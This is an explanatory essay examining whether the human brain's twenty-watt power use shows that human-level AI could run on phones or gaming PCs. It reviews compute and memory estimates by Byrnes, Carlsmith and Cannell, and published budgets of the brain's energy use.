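# The Human Brain as Evidence That General Intelligence Can Run on Low Power

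## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to work?

The human brain runs on about twenty watts, less than many laptops draw under heavy load. With that power a person can hold a conversation, learn a trade, prove a theorem or run a company. Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a phone, a laptop or a gaming PC could do the same, once someone has worked out the right program. Whether they are right matters for regulation, because regulators can find a data centre far more easily than a gaming PC.

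Hardly anyone disputes that the human brain runs on about twenty watts, but people disagree about what follows from that. The University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* gives the figure as twenty watts or less, then criticizes how much electricity AI uses.

### The argument and its premises

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, comes close to stating the core of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay on how suddenly AI might overtake people. He doubts that large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots) will ever do things like found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. But he writes that "it's clearly possible for some algorithm to do those things, because humans can!"

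That line contains no watts and no gaming PC. Getting from there to a device on somebody's desk takes several more steps:

1. The brain has general intelligence, and it runs on about twenty watts.
2. Chips can do what the brain does. Nothing essential depends on living tissue.
3. A consumer device can do the necessary arithmetic at about human speed.
4. The same device can hold what the system has to know, and can read it back fast enough.
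5. People, or AI systems working for them, can find the algorithms.
6. The result would be human-level, meaning that it matches a capable person across intellectual work, or would at least be capable enough to be dangerous.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. Someone who is certain of the first and 80 percent confident in each of the others, given the ones before it, should be about 33 percent confident in the conclusion. A system could be dangerous without doing everything a brain does, though, and in that case the arithmetic and memory need only be enough for the dangerous abilities.

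### What an existence proof settles

People who argue this way often call the brain an existence proof, meaning a single real example that shows something is possible but not how to do it or what else it would require. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the phrase in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and says he chose that standard because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far". He is impressed by the mind's generality, since minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build telescopes and jets.

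The human brain proves that physics allows general intelligence on twenty watts, and there are eight billion examples. It is much weaker evidence that engineers can build such a system from other materials. Leaves prove that sunlight, water and air can make fuel at room temperature, but although chemists have known this for a very long time, that knowledge has not yet led to a cheap factory that does the same.

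The brain shows that general intelligence can run on twenty watts. If the brain's work is computation, it also supports the claim that chips could do the same work. But the brain relies on a dense three-dimensional tangle of cells, about two decades of learning, and a design produced by evolution, so it doesn't prove that a flat piece of silicon without these could match it on the same power. It also doesn't show how much arithmetic and memory general intelligence needs until somebody estimates how much of each the brain uses.

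In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes takes the existence proof further than most people do by applying it to the algorithm. He argues that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design, without modification, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rocket ships, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have not found, and locates it mainly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

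This is a good reason to think the method is short, but it may still be hard to find, as Byrnes acknowledges. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the accompanying simulations are highly simplified. He compares the problem to the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that might have an elegant proof, though nobody has found one.

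Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, raises two objections to the argument in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). One is that "human intelligence is not general at all", because evolution specialised it for what helped the species survive. As evidence, he notes that a $30 gadget can beat you at chess. The argument still works if "general intelligence" means "the ability to do the intellectual work that people do", and LeCun himself has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. The chess gadget even slightly supports the argument, because it shows that with almost no energy, a chip can do work that strains a brain.

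LeCun also objects that a team of ten people working in secret cannot solve human-level AI, because a problem that hard takes the whole scientific community. If he is right, the discovery will come later and in public, which rules out the sudden surprise that Byrnes fears. But the method could still reach gaming PCs, and a published method would reach them sooner than a secret one.

### Neurons, chips and the units for comparing them

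A neuron is a nerve cell that sends short electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, according to the count Los Alamos National Laboratory uses when comparing the brain with brain-inspired computers. Researchers usually count the brain's operations in synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

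Most synapses are quiet most of the time. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), estimates that the average synapse receives between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second. With 100 trillion synapses, that gives 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second.

Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it does per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 0.37 by 2.4. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of these operations at once and were originally built to draw video games. The GPU that comes up most in this debate is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a top gaming card when Byrnes wrote about it in January 2023. It can do 83 trillion (8.3 × 10^13) FLOP/s.

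That number is very close to the estimate of synaptic events, but nobody has shown that one synaptic event is equivalent to one FLOP. Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power, which Byrnes starts from, gives a range of 1 to 100 FLOPs per event.

A computer also has to move data. A trained AI model consists largely of stored numbers, called parameters, which are kept in memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. The chip must fetch these numbers before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, about 1,000 gigabytes (10^12 bytes) for the RTX 4090. The card can therefore do about 83 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Unless the program reuses each number many times, the arithmetic circuits stand idle.

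How much this matters depends on how much data must be fetched. The card could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. If a system needed one byte for each of the brain's synapses, the data would not fit on the card, and reading it once at the same speed would take a hundred seconds. Brains do not have this problem in the same form, because a synapse both stores information and takes part in the computing.

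The computation needed to run a finished system is also different from the computation needed to produce it, which is called training. An AI that runs on a gaming PC might still have needed a giant data centre to train. Byrnes points out that the ratio of training to running computation seems much smaller for brains than for LLMs. Raising a newborn into a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that the ratio might be several hundred million.

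How to read an estimate of the brain's computing depends on whether it assumes emulation or reimplementation. Emulation copies the brain's parts in software, down to some level of detail, while reimplementation carries out the same method in whatever way suits the chip. Byrnes illustrates the difference with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful emulator keep up on a PC a thousand times faster. Looser emulators had run the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz PCs, with occasional wrong pixels and a few patches.

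Critics of Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who made an earlier and much higher estimate of how much computing the brain does, make the same point in *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*. They object that he assumes programmers will find no shortcut where evolution used brute force.

### Why twenty watts does not fix the hardware

The weakest join in the popular version of the argument is between the watts and the chip. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of use, one joule per second. So a machine's power is a product:

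power = operations per second × energy per operation

The brain's power use, twenty watts, equals the number of operations it performs each second multiplied by the energy each one uses. Only the power is well known. If the brain's work amounts to 10^14 operations a second, each uses 200 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), but if it amounts to 10^17, each uses 0.2 femtojoules.

A chip's power use is also its operations per second multiplied by its energy per operation. Engineers can measure the energy per operation, but they don't know how many operations per second a human-level program would need. The brain's twenty watts doesn't supply either number, because it reflects only how efficiently neurons work. A person can therefore accept the figure and consistently believe that human-level AI needs a power station, or that it could run on a phone.

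The energy each device could use per operation depends on the missing number, the size of the job. The table gives that energy for two guesses. Byrnes treats the lower guess as a generous ceiling. The higher one comes from Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and brain efficiency, who gave it in a reply to Byrnes as the computation needed to run a model of the brain's sparse wiring on a GPU. The power levels for the three devices are round numbers to simplify the arithmetic, not ratings of particular products.

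| Machine | Power | Energy per operation if the job takes 10^14 per second | Energy per operation if the job takes 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 200 femtojoules | 0.2 femtojoules |
| Phone | 5 W | 50 femtojoules | 0.05 femtojoules |
| Laptop | 50 W | 500 femtojoules | 0.5 femtojoules |
| Gaming PC | 500 W | 5,000 femtojoules | 5 femtojoules |

An RTX 4090 in a PC that draws 500 watts spends about 6,000 femtojoules per operation. On the lower guess, that is nearly efficient enough, which is why the debate focuses on gaming PCs. A laptop would have to be about 12 times as efficient as that PC, and a phone about 120 times. Some of that gap closes if the program can use shorter, less exact numbers, which take less energy to multiply. On the higher guess, even the gaming PC would have to be more than a thousand times as efficient.

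"Consumer device" therefore covers several different claims, and evidence that favours the gaming PC may do nothing for the phone.

Byrnes does not rest his case on energy. When Cannell pressed him on it in the comments under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he answered that nobody would care if a chip took a thousand times the brain's energy for the same work. A thousand times the brain's twenty watts is twenty kilowatts, which at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs two dollars an hour, well under his local minimum wage. This seems right as economics, but an ordinary wall socket can't supply twenty kilowatts. His reply therefore supports the claim that AI could be cheap to run, while the claim that it could run on a home computer depends on the estimates of arithmetic and memory.

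In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell distinguishes several kinds of efficiency: operations per joule, how much computing fits in a given space, how long a task takes, how few steps a circuit needs, and how much data a learner has to see. A chip could be faster than the brain but much less energy-efficient.

### How little hardware people think it would take

The boldest claims come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Byrnes quotes. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably do "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with worse fine motor control. He made a weaker claim about human programmers, saying he would not be surprised if their ingenuity "asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995". He did not know whether they would need closer to a hundred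 years or a thousand to get fairly close to that.

These claims are about where algorithms end up after unlimited refinement, so they are compatible with human-level AI needing a data centre for a very long time. Byrnes knows of no written justification for them, and he has objections to the 286 claim. One, which he takes from another commenter, is that a system processing live video has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and that alone exceeds the chip's clock speed. Even modest video, at 640 by 480 pixels and thirty frames a second, comes to about 9 million pixels a second, and a 286 ran at roughly 10 million cycles a second.

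A system that worked only through text would avoid that objection but still face the one about memory. A 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, a limit that even a superintelligent programmer could not raise. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of stored knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out the rest whenever it is needed. He calls this a hunch, but it seems a good one.

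He then drops the subject, because his own question needs far less. If an RTX 4090 is enough for human-level AI, the technology will be everywhere and almost impossible to police, and the same holds if the card is far more than enough. His probabilities from January 2023 are:

- 75 percent that one high-end gaming PC of that date, with an RTX 4090, is enough for human-level AI at human speed.
- 85 percent that one high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 will be enough, at no less than 20 percent of human speed.

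Byrnes uses "human-level" to mean able to invent science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, a much higher bar than matching a capable person. He also allows about three years of refinement after the method becomes widely known, and he counts only the resources needed to run the system.

He treats the brain as an upper bound. He allows one FLOP for each synaptic event, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what the card can do. He thinks the true requirement is much lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because programmers would reimplement the brain's method instead of simulating its neurons. He admits that he doesn't justify that factor. He estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to 100 in June 2024 without changing either probability.

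Byrnes lists the ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, starting with the most likely. Researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, and make up for it with brute-force computation. There might be something that nobody has thought of. Or his memory estimate might be wrong because it should be based on the number of synapses, which would mean 10 to 100 terabytes. In any of these cases a gaming PC would not be enough, and the first is hard to rule out while nobody knows how the cortex works.

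When Byrnes wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus had a much higher estimate than his. The median guess of 108 people was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s. This is more surprising because, by Byrnes's account, the Metaculus question set a much lower bar than matching von Neumann. He suspects that the forecasters were picturing today's kind of AI scaled up, with no important new algorithms.

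Cannell disagrees on more technical grounds. He replied that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large dense tables of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. He also estimated that a model with as many synapses as the brain would need about a hundred RTX 4090s just to read its memory fast enough. Byrnes thinks this assumes a copy of the brain's wiring, when a compressed version of the brain's knowledge would be enough. Cannell answers that compressed knowledge takes more computing to use. Neither has a working system to support his position, so the dispute remains open.

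In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a GPU's arithmetic and its memory traffic differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He expects AGI to need about as much training computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is well beyond what household computers can provide. Dettmers goes further in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, arguing from what he calls the physical reality of computation.

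By June 2025 Byrnes had moved in the opposite direction. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that human-level, human-speed AI will take "something like one consumer gaming GPU", now including training from scratch. He expects a new kind of AI to reach that level with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. He declines to defend the guess there and refers readers to his 2023 essay, which deals mostly with running a system. That essay's short passage on training relies on the twentyfold ratio between a childhood and a working year, so the newer claim has much thinner support than the older one.

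Researchers who cite the brain's energy use mostly want better hardware and lower electricity bills. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that brains manage lifelong learning and flexible reasoning on orders of magnitude less energy than AI uses, and they look for the biological principles responsible. This both supports and weakens the argument about phones and PCs, because it confirms that a far more energy-efficient way of learning exists but also shows how far present AI is from having it.

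*Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) estimated that LLMs on ordinary GPUs handle language about as efficiently as people, or more so, using conversation at 100 to 300 words a minute as the human benchmark. This seems to contradict claims that brains are more efficient than computers. But the comparison included any model that scored at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 system far less capable than a person, so it shows that producing fluent text takes little energy and leaves open how much energy good thinking requires.

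Toyoizumi and colleagues stress the energy used in learning over a lifetime, while the language comparison concerns running trained models, so both findings can be true. Together they make Byrnes's 2023 claim, about running a system, much easier to believe than his 2025 claim about training one.

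## Where do the brain's twenty watts go?

Researchers can't measure a living brain's power directly, so they calculate it from the fuel the brain burns. Nearly all of that fuel is glucose, a sugar that arrives in the blood and reacts with oxygen inside the cells. Researchers can convert the amount of glucose or oxygen a brain uses per minute into watts.

### How researchers measure the brain's power

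To measure glucose use, researchers inject a radioactive tracer that resembles glucose and follow it with a positron-emission tomography (PET) scanner. Brain cells absorb the tracer but can't break it down past the first step, so it stays in the cells that were using fuel. To measure oxygen use, researchers multiply blood flow by the difference in oxygen content between the blood entering the brain and the blood leaving it.

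Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, used published measurements of the brain's glucose and oxygen consumption. A gram of human brain uses about 0.31 micromoles of glucose and 0.035 millilitres of oxygen a minute. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms, that comes to 468 micromoles of glucose and 53 millilitres of oxygen. Burning a mole of glucose completely releases about 2.8 million joules, or about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen consumed. So the glucose figure gives about 22 watts and the oxygen figure about 18.

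The two results differ partly because the brain burns some of its glucose incompletely. The estimates also depend on the brain's weight. At the same rates, a 1.35-kilogram brain would use about 20 watts by the glucose method and 16 by the oxygen method. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 17 watts. The difference between 17 and 20 watts comes from slightly different choices about method and weight, and it doesn't affect the argument about phones and gaming PCs.

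Many popular sources skip the measurements and estimate the brain's power from the body's. The brain accounts for about a fifth of the body's energy use at rest, and a resting body uses about 100 watts, which gives 20 watts for the brain. One estimate in Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* starts from a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day and gets 23 watts.

All these figures measure the energy in the fuel. Cells can't run on glucose directly, so they use it to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that powers the cell's machinery. Roughly half of the energy in glucose turns to heat in the process, so twenty watts of glucose provides only about ten watts of ATP. Some of the smallest figures in this debate are watts of ATP, and people often compare them directly with the twenty watts of glucose.

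### The budget, step by step

Most of the ATP drives pumps that keep sodium ions (electrically charged atoms) mostly outside a neuron and potassium ions mostly inside. This imbalance creates a voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. Ions leak through the membrane all the time, so the pumps have to use energy to maintain this voltage, called the resting potential, even when the neuron is silent.

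When the neuron fires, channels in its membrane open, sodium rushes in and potassium rushes out. The pumps then have to move the ions back. At the end of the axon, the neuron's output fibre, the spike lets in calcium, which triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels in the next neuron. Ions flow through them as a synaptic current, and that neuron's pumps must move them back. Neighbouring cells called astrocytes collect the used glutamate and return it for recycling, which also takes ATP. Every cell also has to maintain itself, which neuroscientists call housekeeping.

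In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated how much energy these steps use in the rat neocortex, with neurons firing four times a second on average. For each event, they estimated how many ions move, how much ATP the pumps need to move them back, and how often the event happens. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, they attributed 47 percent of the energy to spikes, 34 percent to synaptic currents, 13 percent to resting potentials and 6 percent to glutamate recycling and calcium. These shares add up to 100 percent without housekeeping.

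Attwell and Laughlin's spike estimate was too high because they extrapolated from the squid giant axon. Its sodium and potassium channels stay open together for longer than those in vertebrate axons, so more ions flow in and out without changing the voltage much. Vertebrate axons waste far fewer ions. A spike lets in only about 25 percent more sodium than the theoretical minimum, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review.

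Howarth and colleagues published a revised budget in 2012, based on rodent data. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that this budget assigns about 20 percent of the energy in grey matter to spikes and about 50 percent to synaptic currents, again excluding housekeeping. One spike uses about 119 million ATP molecules, so a neuron firing four times a second uses about 475 million a second on spikes, out of about 2.2 billion in all. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* gives almost the same shares, from a related analysis by Harris and colleagues, and adds 20 percent for resting potentials.

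Jamadar and colleagues use the table's third budget for grey matter, where the cell bodies and most synapses are.

| Use of energy | Attwell and Laughlin, 2001 (rat) | Howarth and colleagues, 2012 (rodents) | Jamadar and colleagues, 2025 (grey matter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | about 20% | 9% |
| Synaptic currents | 34% | about 50% | 49% |
| Transmitter recycling and calcium | 6% | about 10%, by subtraction | 12% |
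| Resting potentials | 13% | about 20% | 20% |
| Housekeeping | left out | left out | 11% |

Over eleven years of revisions, and then in a later energy budget calculated on a different basis, spikes went from the brain's largest estimated use of energy to one of its smallest, and synaptic currents became the largest.

White matter consists mostly of long, insulated axons that connect distant regions. By the same account, it uses only 18 percent of its energy for signalling, with 58 percent going to resting potentials and 24 percent to housekeeping. Yu, Herman and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, call the division between signalling and other uses of energy in the human brain "highly debated". They combined a bottom-up calculation with measurements of metabolism in gray and white matter, which is a better test than a calculation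 alone.

The share of the brain's energy that goes to housekeeping, the routine maintenance of its cells, is the least certain. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of juvenile rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding the cell's internal scaffolding used the most oxygen, with actin accounting for 25 percent of the slices' total and microtubules for 22 percent. Making fats used 18 percent, and making proteins used little. These percentages may be much too high for a waking adult, because a growing brain probably does more building than an adult one and a slice receives no sensory input.

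Other estimates of housekeeping's share of energy use include a third, from a University of Minnesota scanning study reported in Scientific American, and a quarter in mouse cortex, which Laughlin gave in an interview with Richardson (2019). The estimates differ partly because researchers define housekeeping differently. Attwell and Laughlin count the energy for resting potentials as signalling, since a neuron can't fire without one, but Jamadar and colleagues count it as non-signalling.

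### Computing and communicating

These budgets sort the costs by chemical process. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert sort them by purpose. They treat a neuron as computing when it combines the inputs arriving at its synapses, which determines when it fires. Communication is sending the result to other neurons, including the spike travelling down the axon and the release of transmitter at the end. They estimate that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP for computation and 3.5 watts for communication.

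"Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex ..." checks its energy estimates by calculating how many synaptic events a neuron should need before it fires if evolution had made its computing as energy-efficient as possible. The calculation gave about 2,000, and a separate estimate from the data gave about 2,500. The prediction depends on the energy costs of both communication and computation. If computation were the only cost, the most efficient neuron would be different.

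The ratio of 35 is much less certain than it sounds, because Levy's other estimates with colleagues differ widely from it and from each other. An earlier version of the same work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at more than 20 times as much. Before that, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had assigned 99.998 percent of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to one.

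Other energy estimates can reverse the result. In the grey-matter figures that Jamadar and colleagues use, computing accounts for 49 percent if all synaptic energy use counts as computation, while spikes, calcium and recycling together account for 21 percent. Different assumptions about firing rates and currents may explain some of the gap between estimates, but much of it depends on what counts as computing. Long-distance signalling still seems likely to use a lot of energy, since the brain keeps most of its connections short.

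### How little hard thinking adds

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that solving a difficult problem raises the brain's energy use to only about 5 percent above its resting rate, an increase of roughly one watt. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) explains that they reached this figure by reviewing studies, including their own, that compared glucose use and blood flow during tasks and at rest. Those measurements miss a little of the energy, because brain tissue can also make ATP from some amino acids.

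More than half a century ago, Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues noticed that tasks barely change the brain's total energy consumption. The neurologist Marcus Raichle, who called the unexplained remainder the brain's "dark energy", reports in *The restless brain* (2015) that tasks often increase consumption by less than 5 percent.

The few studies that measured glucose use in the whole brain during a task found increases ranging from none to about 10 percent. Brain scans can suggest a larger increase because they show particular regions becoming much more active. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka's 2025 review, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*, which had not yet been peer reviewed, found that a task can raise a region's energy use by up to 50 percent. But other regions become less active at the same time, especially those that are busiest when people let their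 minds wander.

Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka also examined the popular claim that chess players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. In the laboratory, professionals did not use significantly more energy playing a match than sitting at rest. Learning may be a partial exception, since energy use tends to be highest when a person is learning a completely new skill and can return to the resting level with practice.

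Jamadar and colleagues describe a study that tracked glucose use and blood flow together. The largest change came when people went from resting to an easy task, and making the task harder added little.

The resting brain is still active. It regulates the body, listens for noises, stores memories and wanders from thought to thought. Herculano-Houzel notes that the brain's glucose or oxygen use falls by about 45 percent when anaesthetics make people unconscious, which gives a rough idea of how much this background activity matters. Jamadar and colleagues report a theoretical argument that background activity keeps the brain ready, and that a much quieter brain would be slow to start a task.

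The budget also limits how many neurons can be busy at once. In 2003 Peter Lennie, a vision scientist, took the measured energy use of the human cortex and subtracted what the cells need for upkeep and resting potentials. This left about 3.9 × 10^20 ATP molecules a minute, 13 percent of the total, for everything that spikes set in motion. He estimated that each spike in a human neuron costs about 2.2 billion ATP molecules, including its effects at synapses, and took the cortex to have 19 billion neurons. Then:

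3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 9 spikes per neuron per minute

The cortex therefore has enough energy for its average neuron to fire about once every six seconds. If a busy neuron fires 16 times a second, only about 1 percent of the cortex's neurons can be busy at once, the same figure as in National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb*. This is a rough estimate, because Lennie calculated the energy per spike by scaling up a rat figure, and researchers have since revised the rat figures. The average firing rate is within the 0.1 to 1 spikes a second that Byrnes assumed for the average synapse.

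The other 99 percent of neurons are still needed, because different neurons are active at different moments, much as a person uses only a few words of their vocabulary in any one sentence.

### The cost of a neuron across species

To test whether human neurons use an unusually small or large amount of energy, Herculano-Houzel divided the glucose use of the whole brain by its number of neurons in the mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. She and her colleagues had counted the neurons by dissolving brain tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei floating freely, and counting the nuclei in samples.

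A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. Across all six species, the number of neurons varies by a factor of more than 1,200, but glucose use per neuron varies by only 40 percent. Human glucose use per neuron is within 5 percent of the mouse figure. Both brains use about a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron, so a whole mouse brain runs on about 0.017 watts.

The number of neurons in the human brain then explains why it uses a fifth of the body's energy despite being only 2 percent of its weight. People have the most neurons of the six species, about ten times as many as Herculano-Houzel would expect in a rodent brain of the same size, because neuron density falls much more slowly with brain size in primates than in rodents. If the pattern holds, any mammal's brain with 86 billion neurons would use roughly twenty watts, regardless of the animal's intelligence.

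Energy use within a brain varies widely around the average. A neuron in the cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that holds about 80 percent of the neurons. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling in the human brain's more recently expanded regions uses up to 67 percent more energy than in regions for sensing and movement. Six species, all of them rodents or primates, is also a small sample.

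### Could a machine do without the rest?

By the figures in this section, the cortex computes on 0.1 watts, and hard thought adds only one watt to the resting rate. It would be a shortcut to conclude that intelligence may need a watt or less, which would leave a phone drawing five watts with power to spare.

The one-watt version of the claim includes only the extra energy used for a little more thinking, not the energy needed to be able to think at all. Similarly, an airliner burns only slightly more fuel when one more passenger boards, but that extra fuel alone couldn't fly the passenger to Tokyo. A person doing mental arithmetic relies on memories, language and attention that the brain was already using energy to maintain.

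The 0.1-watt version leaves out communication, which the brain needs to turn billions of small calculations into one large one. A neuron gets its inputs only because thousands of other neurons have sent their results, and if it can't send its own, it contributes nothing to a thought. Upkeep is also hard to leave out, since without resting potentials there would be no spikes or synaptic currents.

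A chip could still avoid some of this energy use, because it doesn't have to rebuild its own scaffolding, make fats or recycle glutamate. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite recent evidence that neurons may need to keep firing to prevent a build-up of toxic by-products. If so, some spikes serve the cell's health. Part of the twenty watts therefore probably has nothing to do with intelligence, but nobody knows how large that part is, because the budgets divide energy among chemical processes, and a single process can serve both thought and survival.

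Chips have overheads too. By one estimate in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

The philosopher Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), would go further. She argues that evolution made the brain efficient by exploiting the particular properties of living cells, so engineers can't reproduce what it does in another material without a drastic loss of efficiency. For example, spikes trigger the release of chemicals whose effects depend on the shapes of particular molecules. On this view, it is a mistake to separate the brain's computing from its biology. Her conclusion assumes that a machine has to work in a brain-like way to match what people can do, but a reimplementation might get the same results by a method that suits silicon better. Still,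 her argument is a good reason to doubt that anyone can subtract the energy that goes into the brain's biology and treat the remainder as what a chip would need.

Using the smaller figure of 0.1 watts also sets a harder target for chips. At 10^14 synaptic events a second, it allows only 1 femtojoule per event, compared with 200 if the brain's full 20 watts are counted. A gaming PC with an RTX 4090 uses about 6,000 femtojoules per operation, but that includes the memory, the fans and everything else that draws power, so a fair comparison has to count the whole brain as well.

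## How much computing does the brain do?

Nobody has measured how many operations the brain does each second. Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate the number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to predict when AI would be able to do what people do. His background is in philosophy, so he consulted more than thirty experts, but he warns that those willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

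In a 2020 report, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match the human brain on any intellectual task, such as solving a complicated software problem within an hour or reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. He assumed that the computer already has the right program and as much memory and bandwidth as it needs. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

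Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between how much computing is enough and how much is required. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge you can examine is an old one over the same river. If it contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, you also have to work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. Someone converting neurons into FLOPs has roughly the same problem.

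Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing the brain does. He estimated how much computing it would take to model the brain's mechanisms, and he scaled up from parts of the brain whose work machines can already do. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and looked briefly at how much information passes between neurons. He trusts the modelling method most.

### Counting what happens at synapses

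A lot goes on inside a neuron, but it can affect thinking only by changing the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. So Carlsmith asks what it would take to reproduce the signals, and ignores the rest. Most of the signals that neuroscientists study pass through synapses, which gives a simple formula:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes arriving at each per second × FLOPs per synaptic event

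The table uses his low and high figures. The middle column is the geometric midpoint of each range.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

The number of spikes used to be the least reliable figure. Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Some do at their busiest, but the brain doesn't use enough energy for that to be the average. Peter Lennie, whose calculation also gave the figure of one spike every six seconds, estimated that a cortex averaging 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Recordings can overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells.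 By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. Carlsmith allows that the true average might be nearer 10 if Lennie was badly wrong, which would raise the top of the range to 10^18.

The number of FLOPs per event affects the estimate most. It ranges over a factor of 100, while the other two inputs each range over a factor of 10. It is also the only one of the three that can't be determined by counting, because it depends on which details of a synapse a programmer can safely leave out.

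In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a fixed amount, called the synaptic weight. A computer can do this with one addition. One study estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, compared with the 32-bit numbers in standard FLOPs. But the channels at a real synapse open and close gradually, and the timing may affect when the neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOPs to model this each time a spike reaches a synapse. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to allow for anything he might have missed.

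These estimates assume that a silent synapse needs no computation. If a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, the count rises to between 10^17 and 10^18 updates a second. A computer engineer who commented on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* counted this way, multiplying 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second to get 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second, or about 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. Carlsmith thinks wasted work on silent synapses is an engineering problem that reveals little about what the brain's tasks need. That seems right, though anyone who wants to use gaming cards would have to solve it.

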